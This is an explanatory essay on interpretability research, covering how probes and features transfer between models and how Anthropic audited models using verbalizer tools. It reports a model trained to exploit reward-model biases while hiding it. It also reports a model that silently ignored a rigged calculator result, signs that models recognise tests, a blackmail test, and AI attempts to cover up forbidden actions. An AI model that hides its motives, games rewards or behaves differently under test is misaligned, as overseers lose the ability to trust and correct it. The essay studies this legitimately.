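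*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that some of these entries are not new. One cause is the sparsity penalty, which in the usual design penalizes the length of both directions. If an entry is active at f = 1, the penalty shortens each direction by λ/2, just as it makes a sparse autoencoder underestimate a feature's strength. A concept that the base model represents with a strength below λ/2 therefore gets no base direction, and appears to have been introduced by chat training. In other cases, the base model represents the same concept through a different combination of entries.

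The paper proposes a check called latent scaling, in which the researcher finds the multiple of an apparently new entry's chat direction that best helps to rebuild the base model's activations. If this multiple is close to zero compared with the one for the chat model, that suggests the feature is new. Crosscoders remain a promising way to avoid studying a whole model again, but a researcher who skips this check may waste time on features that were already in the base model.

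### Neurons in separate training runs

Individual neurons carry over much less well between models that start from different random weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 Medium that had the same design and training data. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one version, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four versions and averaged the four correlations.

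Each neuron has tens of thousands of candidates to match, so some correlation would appear by chance. To correct for this, the researchers repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons and subtracted that result. They counted a neuron as universal if its remaining correlation exceeded 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or just over 1%, met this threshold. The share was about the same in Pythia 160M and a little over 4% in GPT-2 Small.

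These universal neurons are mostly easy to understand. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, another to medical text, and another makes the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050. They also seem to matter, since *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that disabling them significantly raises the loss. The paper also reports that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages of training.

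Gurnee and colleagues chose the most favourable conditions they could, so neurons should match even less often between models with different designs or data. But two versions can learn the same things and still have few matching neurons. Suppose one version has a single neuron for four equally common kinds of car, and another has a separate neuron for each kind. If the neurons are either on or off and cars are rare, the single neuron's correlation with each of the four separate neurons is about 0.5, which falls below the cutoff once the chance level is subtracted. Both versions detect the same cars, but a researcher with neuron labels from the first would still have to relabel nearly all the neurons in the second.

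Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this kind of evidence should affect how researchers study models. If mechanisms were largely the same in every model, researchers could build a reference table of circuits and consult it when studying a new one. If low-level details differ in every model, working them out by hand makes less sense, and researchers should put more effort into automated methods.

### Circuits as models grow

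A description of an algorithm can remain accurate even when the parts that carry it out change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The tasks included completing the sentence about John and Mary and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. At each checkpoint, they used an automated method to score every connection, then looked for the smallest circuit of top-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

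In Pythia 160M, attention heads kept changing function during training. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences, such as "Thursday" after "Wednesday", lost that function while a head in a later layer took over. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

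The researchers then checked whether the algorithm for the John and Mary task had changed too. In its three steps, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to direct attention away from John, and the name movers copy the remaining name. For each step, the researchers disabled the heads responsible and divided the effect by that of disabling everything that could have contributed to the step. A score of 100% would mean that those heads accounted for the whole effect. From the time the circuit formed until the end of training, the scores generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The larger models also scored highly.

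This is the best evidence that a finding about one language model can hold for a model many times its size. However, the smallest model that learned the task did not use one type of head that the others used. The number of components in a circuit also tended to increase with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

In GPT-2 Small, the copy suppression heads hurt performance on the John and Mary task by lowering the score of the correct name. In Pythia, they improved performance because they lowered the score of the wrong name, which appears more often in the sentence. A researcher who used the GPT-2 Small account to find these heads in Pythia could still have been wrong about their effect.

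Tigges and colleagues warn that all four tasks are simple enough for small models, and that harder tasks may be solvable in more ways. The Pythia models also share their design and training data, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when both change, as they usually do between different developers' models.

### Directions from one model to another

Features as directions may be easier to transfer than heads or neurons, because the receiving model doesn't need a unit with the same job. It only needs to represent the same property somewhere in its activations. Two models' residual streams have different lengths and no common axes, so researchers first run both on the same text and fit a map between them:

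activations of B ≈ M · (activations of A) + b

Chen and colleagues fitted maps between the activations of small and large models in the same family. They could then apply a small model's dictionary to a large model by translating the large model's activations into the small model's space, applying the dictionary, and translating the result back. The translated dictionary worked better than chance but clearly worse than one made for the large model, partly because it can use only as many dimensions as the small model has.

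A dictionary trained on one model can be a useful starting point for another. Continuing to train a Pythia 70M dictionary on Pythia 160M produced a good reconstruction with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch. If savings like this held for frontier models, a developer could do much of the training once and update the dictionary for each new model size. The developer would still have to label any features that changed.

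Steering gave more uneven results. Chen and colleagues took directions that make Gemma 2 answer in a particular language and transferred them between the models with two billion and nine billion weights. For some languages, the transferred direction worked about as well as the model's own, and for others it hardly worked. It tended to work better for more common languages.

The same split appeared in individual features. A language model rewrote sentences to keep their structure but change their content, such as "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" and "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." These pairs helped separate features for structure from features for meaning. A feature for the last comma in a list is active in both sentences, while a feature for food is active in only one. The structural features mostly transferred well. The features for meaning tended to transfer either very well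 or very badly, perhaps because a larger model uses its extra room for more specific meanings. Even features that transferred successfully could change somewhat. One that switches off an attention head in GPT-2 Small kept that role in GPT-2 Medium, but also had the opposite effect there.

Steering directions have also transferred between models in the same family. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) took steering directions from Llama 3 models with one and three billion weights and applied them to the version with eight billion. In most cases, they had similar effects to the larger model's own directions.

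In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) made the harder comparison, between models from three companies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps between models on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text, without labels for the two concepts they wanted to transfer, truthfulness and positive sentiment. Transferring each concept from each model to the other two gave 12 cases.

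They had to move probes and steering directions differently. A steering direction δ is a change in A's activations, so the map turns it into the change M · δ in B. A probe w gives a score to A's activations. To use it on B, one translates B's activations back into A's space with a reverse map N and scores the result:

w · (N · activations of B) = (Nᵀw) · activations of B

The probe for B is therefore Nᵀw. The researchers fitted N separately from M, so one kind of transfer can succeed when the other fails.

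Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 50%. A borrowed probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the model's own probe. A borrowed steering direction kept 44–93% of the effect of the model's own direction, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 cases. For a third concept, whether the model will fail to answer a question correctly, borrowed probes kept 89–96% and borrowed steering directions kept only 30–79%.

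The percentages for probes understate the loss in accuracy. If a model's own probe ranks 97% of pairs correctly, a borrowed probe that keeps 81–91% of its advantage over chance ranks about 88–93% correctly, so the error rate rises from 3% to 7–12%. That could be enough to show that two models represent truthfulness in related ways, but a developer who wanted to monitor a model for false statements would do much better to train a new probe.

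Sadeghi and Becker report that nine of the 12 cases in their comparison of probes and steering were inconclusive by the criteria they set in advance. The maps fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than they fitted ordinary text, so some of the lost steering effect may come from this poorer fit rather than from a difference between the models. The cases also aren't independent, because the same three models appear in all of them.

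Another study from November, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), allows only a rotation between the two spaces, which leaves less freedom to fit the data. It fits the rotation on one set of concepts and tests it on another, and the two sets share no word stems. Otherwise, a map fitted on "running" could get credit for transferring "run".

All of these methods can save the work of collecting labelled examples for a new model, but they need the activations of both models.

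### Facts, regularities and methods

Researchers can carry three kinds of knowledge from one model to the next, and they differ a lot in how well they travel.

Some facts describe a single model, such as what neuron 447 does in a layer of InceptionV1 or which head in Pythia 160M copies names. They hold for every copy of that model, but evidence from GPT-2 suggests that few facts about individual neurons remain true when a model is retrained from scratch, even on the same data. Far more remain true when the existing weights are trained further.

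Some regularities hold across many models. For example, name mover heads appeared in all the Pythia models that learned the task, generally after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Researchers have found few such regularities so far, mostly in small models on simple tasks. They can use these regularities to decide what to look for in a new model. Testing whether three known kinds of head do a job takes far fewer experiments than finding an unknown circuit.

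Methods carry over between models better than other kinds of knowledge. Activation patching, probes and sparse autoencoders have worked, with some adaptation, on many transformers. Worm researchers have useful methods too, but they don't depend on them in the same way, because what is true of one worm is usually true of the species. White, for example, could use what Sulston had seen in another worm without repeating the observation.

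Evaluators need facts about a particular model to judge whether it is safe to release. They might know from a regularity that similar models have a direction that represents being tested, and they might have a method for looking for it, but they would still have to examine this model to learn whether it has that direction and what the model does with it.

Tools borrowed from an older model are riskiest when they detect nothing. If a probe for test recognition gives a strong signal during a test, evaluators can investigate whether the signal is correct. If the probe gives no signal, the new model may not recognise tests, or the probe may have failed to transfer, as the steering directions for some languages did. To tell which, evaluators need examples in which they already know that the new model recognises a test.

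## What access to internals has achieved on current models

The most direct way to measure how much full weight access helps is to give two investigators the same puzzle about the same model and let only one of them look inside. Anthropic has a model built for such puzzles, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Samuel Marks and colleagues trained in 2025 to have a hidden motive, so that auditors who didn't know it could try to find it.

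### A model with a planted motive

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training, which relied on reward models. These are networks that score a language model's answers so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. The model first learned from made-up documents about a nonexistent research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases, some harmless, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, and some harmful, such as scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

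To win, an auditor has to discover that the model knows about supposed errors in reward models and is exploiting them. Noticing a symptom, such as chocolate in strange recipes, is not enough.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an exercise of this kind with human investigators. One team planted a problem in a model and several others looked for it. More than one found it, and some made good use of interpretability tools. His short account doesn't separate what the tools contributed from what the teams learned in other ways.

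That distinction mattered when Bricken and colleagues had AI agents do the auditing. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the fake documents, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worried that the sparse autoencoder was mostly a complicated way to search the training data. In a real audit, the harmful data might be extremely rare, or there might be no particular documents to find.

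### Turning activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a different tool, the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives the activations h from one token at one layer and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activations. Its output is ĥ.
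3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error ‖h − ĥ‖², and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them.

The score is the share of the variation in the activations that survives the round trip:

score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always answered h̄ would score zero, and a perfect one would score one.

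Descriptions can do well on this score without being true or even readable. The researchers therefore began by training both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the score to 0.3 or 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early runs without the summaries, the descriptions sometimes became gibberish while the score kept rising.

The researchers then repeated the audit, using an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no information about the published game. The agent could prompt the model, and its tools varied between versions of the test. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports by a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until Opus's grades on 22 reports matched their own.

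Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the new tool, but no access to the training data, found the hidden motive in 12–15% of audits. Agents without the tool succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. Access to internals therefore made a clear difference with only one kind of tool, and most audits using it still failed.

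Running more audits would be of limited help, because an auditor who doesn't know the answer would have to work out which report to believe. If each audit succeeds independently, the chance of at least one success in ten is 72–80% with the tool and at most 26% without it.

In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the verbalizer on the answer, and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. The researchers had trained the verbalizer on general text without the fake documents, but it began as a copy of the audited model, which had learned from those documents. So some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than the activations it was given. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it makes the descriptions weaker evidence of what the model was computing at that moment.

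Earlier work on the same model also helped the researchers choose which layer to read. It had found a feature for reward-model biases just before the middle of the network, so they read activations from there. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, as they did in most of their other tests, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing a new model wouldn't know which layer to use, and would have to train the tool at several layers or risk missing the motive.

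Access to the training data was sometimes more useful than access to the activations. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage often searched for "reward model" and found the fake documents almost immediately, and the new tool added nothing. Agents that could search all the data did worse because they mostly looked in the later stages, where they expected the problem to come from. The tool did help these agents. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text didn't reliably help in any version.

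### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than sparse autoencoders did, and took little compute. The tests included prompts unlike the ones the detectors had learned from. There was reason to hope that sparse autoencoders would help with these, because a dictionary entry for harmful intent might depend less on accidents of the training examples. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

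One possible reason is that a classifier built on dictionary entries can use only the information the dictionary has captured, while a linear probe can use anything linearly encoded in the activations.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that, across many datasets, adding sparse autoencoders to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement, though they sometimes performed best on a single dataset. They also seemed good at exposing misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers got much the same results with simpler methods.

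These results count against the idea that researchers have to divide a network into its proper parts before access to its internals becomes useful. They are sometimes also cited against interpretability as a whole, but a linear probe needs the model's activations just as much as a sparse autoencoder does.

Still, a probe can detect only what someone has already thought to look for. An auditor of the planted model could hardly have trained a probe for "exploits the known biases of reward models" without already suspecting that the model did this.

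### Why Claude answered in Russian

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is a better indication of how useful access is in practice, because the planted model is artificial and its makers knew what was wrong with it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbalizer over one conversation that ended in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained anything that might suggest it. The word "vodka" came later in the prompt, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". In four more conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions also mentioned the eventual language early and often, and hardly mentioned other foreign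 languages.

The model seemed to have learned to guess a user's real native language from tiny cues. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer mistakenly left untranslated. They searched the data and found such examples.

This is a good use of internals because it led to a specific, correct prediction about something outside the network. However, nobody ran a controlled comparison by giving the same transcripts to a second team without the tool, and an experienced engineer might have suspected untranslated answers anyway.

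In another case from the same audit, Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's result. The researchers asked it to do a sum with the answer 491 and rigged the calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the calculator, and circuit tracing supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active from the original question onwards, and it outweighed the one for the calculator's 92. The researchers got their hypothesis from the verbalizer, but they needed circuit tracing, which is older and more laborious, to see how the two features affected the answer.

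The team also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. For each transcript, they took descriptions of 50 random tokens from the model's answers and checked whether any referred to a test. Anthropic reports such references on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. In the destructive-behaviour test, the model never wrote that it suspected a test, so reading the transcripts alone would not have revealed these signs.

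No one can check these figures against what the model actually represented, so the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. Signs that the model recognized a test became less frequent or stayed the same in all 11, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. The measure also misses some cases. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test, and reading the text revealed this more often than the 50 sampled tokens did.

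Verbalizers also produce false statements. In the researchers' test of a rhyming couplet, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than details, or when they recur over several tokens. Readers can easily catch false statements about the text, but they have no similar way to check statements about the model's reasoning.

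The method also takes a lot of compute. Each description uses 500 tokens, so reading one layer of a 10,000-token transcript takes five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full.

### Can interpretability keep up?

These results are useful but far from a complete account of any model. People in and around the field disagree about whether such an account is possible and whether anyone could produce one in time.

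In 2025, Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He would bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers will have something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up that reliably finds problems even in very advanced models. His confidence came mainly from recent work on circuits and from the auditing exercise. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. A success rate of 12–15% on a small model from 2024 suggests that this goal is still some distance away, although the test was hard because those agents had no training data to search.

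If interpretability is advancing too slowly to keep up with AI capabilities, one remedy is to slow capabilities down. Amodei hoped that export controls on chips would give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, part of which they could spend on making models safer. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has since decided on its own to postpone training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and has moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Those projects include security and monitoring as well as alignment, so interpretability will get only part of the benefit. Six weeks is also very little time if the science needs five to ten years.

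Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that more time would be enough. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that large neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and no single part explains much. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a kilobyte. An explanation that short has to leave out unusual cases, and the dangers often lie in those cases.

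In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of components that seemed to perform one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so they may have been only part of how the model did the task.

The argument about unusual cases is the hardest to answer, because those are the cases a safety evaluator cares about. The comparison with the weather is less convincing, because air molecules are interchangeable, unlike the units of a network. Lillicrap and Kording make the same objection to comparing networks with a gas. If Cammarata's finding that most neurons have one main function holds up, the parts of a network would also be more informative than Hendrycks and Hiscott expect.

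They instead recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks has worked on this approach himself. It also requires access to activations, so the disagreement is about the level at which to study a network's internals.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) responds to this kind of scepticism by comparing AI research to biology. He argues that networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Biologists are not put off by their task, and he thinks AI researchers should be just as ambitious. This is a fair answer to the claim that networks are too complex to understand at all, but it doesn't address the fact that biologists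 can spend decades on one species.

Potts, who works at Stanford, says more frankly than most defenders of interpretability that gains in safety have come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and building software carefully, though he credits the field with several improvements to network design. His example is the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the model's instructions. As far as the public knows, no study of circuits or activations played a part.

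Potts would rely on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks. He would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually as situations become more adversarial. He wrote this in August 2025, before the audit of Opus 4.6 traced the model's language switching to bad training data. That result comes closer to the success story he was missing, though answering in the wrong language is a fairly mild fault.

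According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from complete reverse engineering and now tries to make practical progress wherever it can. The team recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for the real goal, then trying the simplest methods first (prompting, probes, steering, or reading the model's written reasoning). It recommends developing more elaborate methods only after these have failed.

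Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explains the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In the first half of that year it kept improving their scores for reconstructing activations, but Nanda doesn't think he learned much from this, because the scores didn't show whether the autoencoders were useful for anything. He also describes a case in which a very simple method, subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another, worked when the sophisticated methods had been useless.

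Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the same kind of subtraction in the audit of Opus 4.6. The auditors recorded the model's activations on two matching prompts, one with a statement that the model was being tested and one without, and subtracted the second set from the first. The model showed signs of recognizing a test more often when they added this difference to the residual stream, and less often when they subtracted it. The method requires two prompts and full access to the weights, but no dictionary or circuit map.

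Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the preceding year, it moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

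One reason Lindsey gives is that safety staff need interpretability now, to understand misbehaviour, catch it as it happens and predict the effects of training. Another is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators also needed to explain several incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. They often want to know what led a model to act as it did, and its written reasoning may not show this.

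Behavioural testing has produced most of the safety gains so far, as Potts concedes, but partly because models used to write down so much of what they were doing. As they write down less, examining their internals becomes more valuable, even if the tools for doing so don't improve.

### How much of a model's service the tools can cover

Usefulness within 6 to 18 months is a demanding target when models are replaced as quickly as they are now. A simple formula illustrates how replacement and transfer interact. It is a hypothetical calculation that comes from none of these authors. Suppose the tools for a new model take L months to build from scratch, the model serves for T months, and transfer from older models saves a share s of the work. The tools are then ready after (1 − s)L months, and the share of the model's service that they cover is

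covered share = max(0, 1 − (1 − s)L/T)

The table uses an L of four months and compares service lengths of two months (about how long a recent version of Claude Opus has remained the newest), six months (a typical stay in ChatGPT) and 16 months (roughly GPT-5's time in OpenAI's API).

| Months of service (T) | No transfer (s = 0) | Half the work saved (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 33% | 67% |
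| 16 | 75% | 88% |

Carrying work over from one model to the next makes a big difference when new models arrive every six months. If they arrive every two months, more than half the work has to carry over to help at all, because saving only half means the tools are ready just as the next model arrives.

L varies greatly from tool to tool, although the formula treats it as one number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B in a day and a half on 16 GPUs, which would cost about $1,700 at $3 per GPU-hour. With L at a day and a half, the tool covers over 97% of a service as short as two months, though learning which of its descriptions to trust takes longer.

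A month counts as covered if tools exist, but those tools may still miss what matters, as they did in most audits of the planted model. The formula also counts every month equally, although the most important decision about a model, whether to release it, comes before the first month.

The largest omission is work that starts before release. If a developer starts two months early and can reuse half of its earlier work, its tools are ready on release day, and the covered share rises from zero to 100% even for a model that lasts two months. Anthropic already starts some of this work before release. It found the language switching in early versions of Opus 4.6, and it usually trains its natural language autoencoders on unfinished versions of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the autoencoders also seem to work on related versions, though they haven't studied this carefully. Outside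 researchers can't start until a developer publishes the weights, so the figures in the table fit their situation better than Anthropic's.
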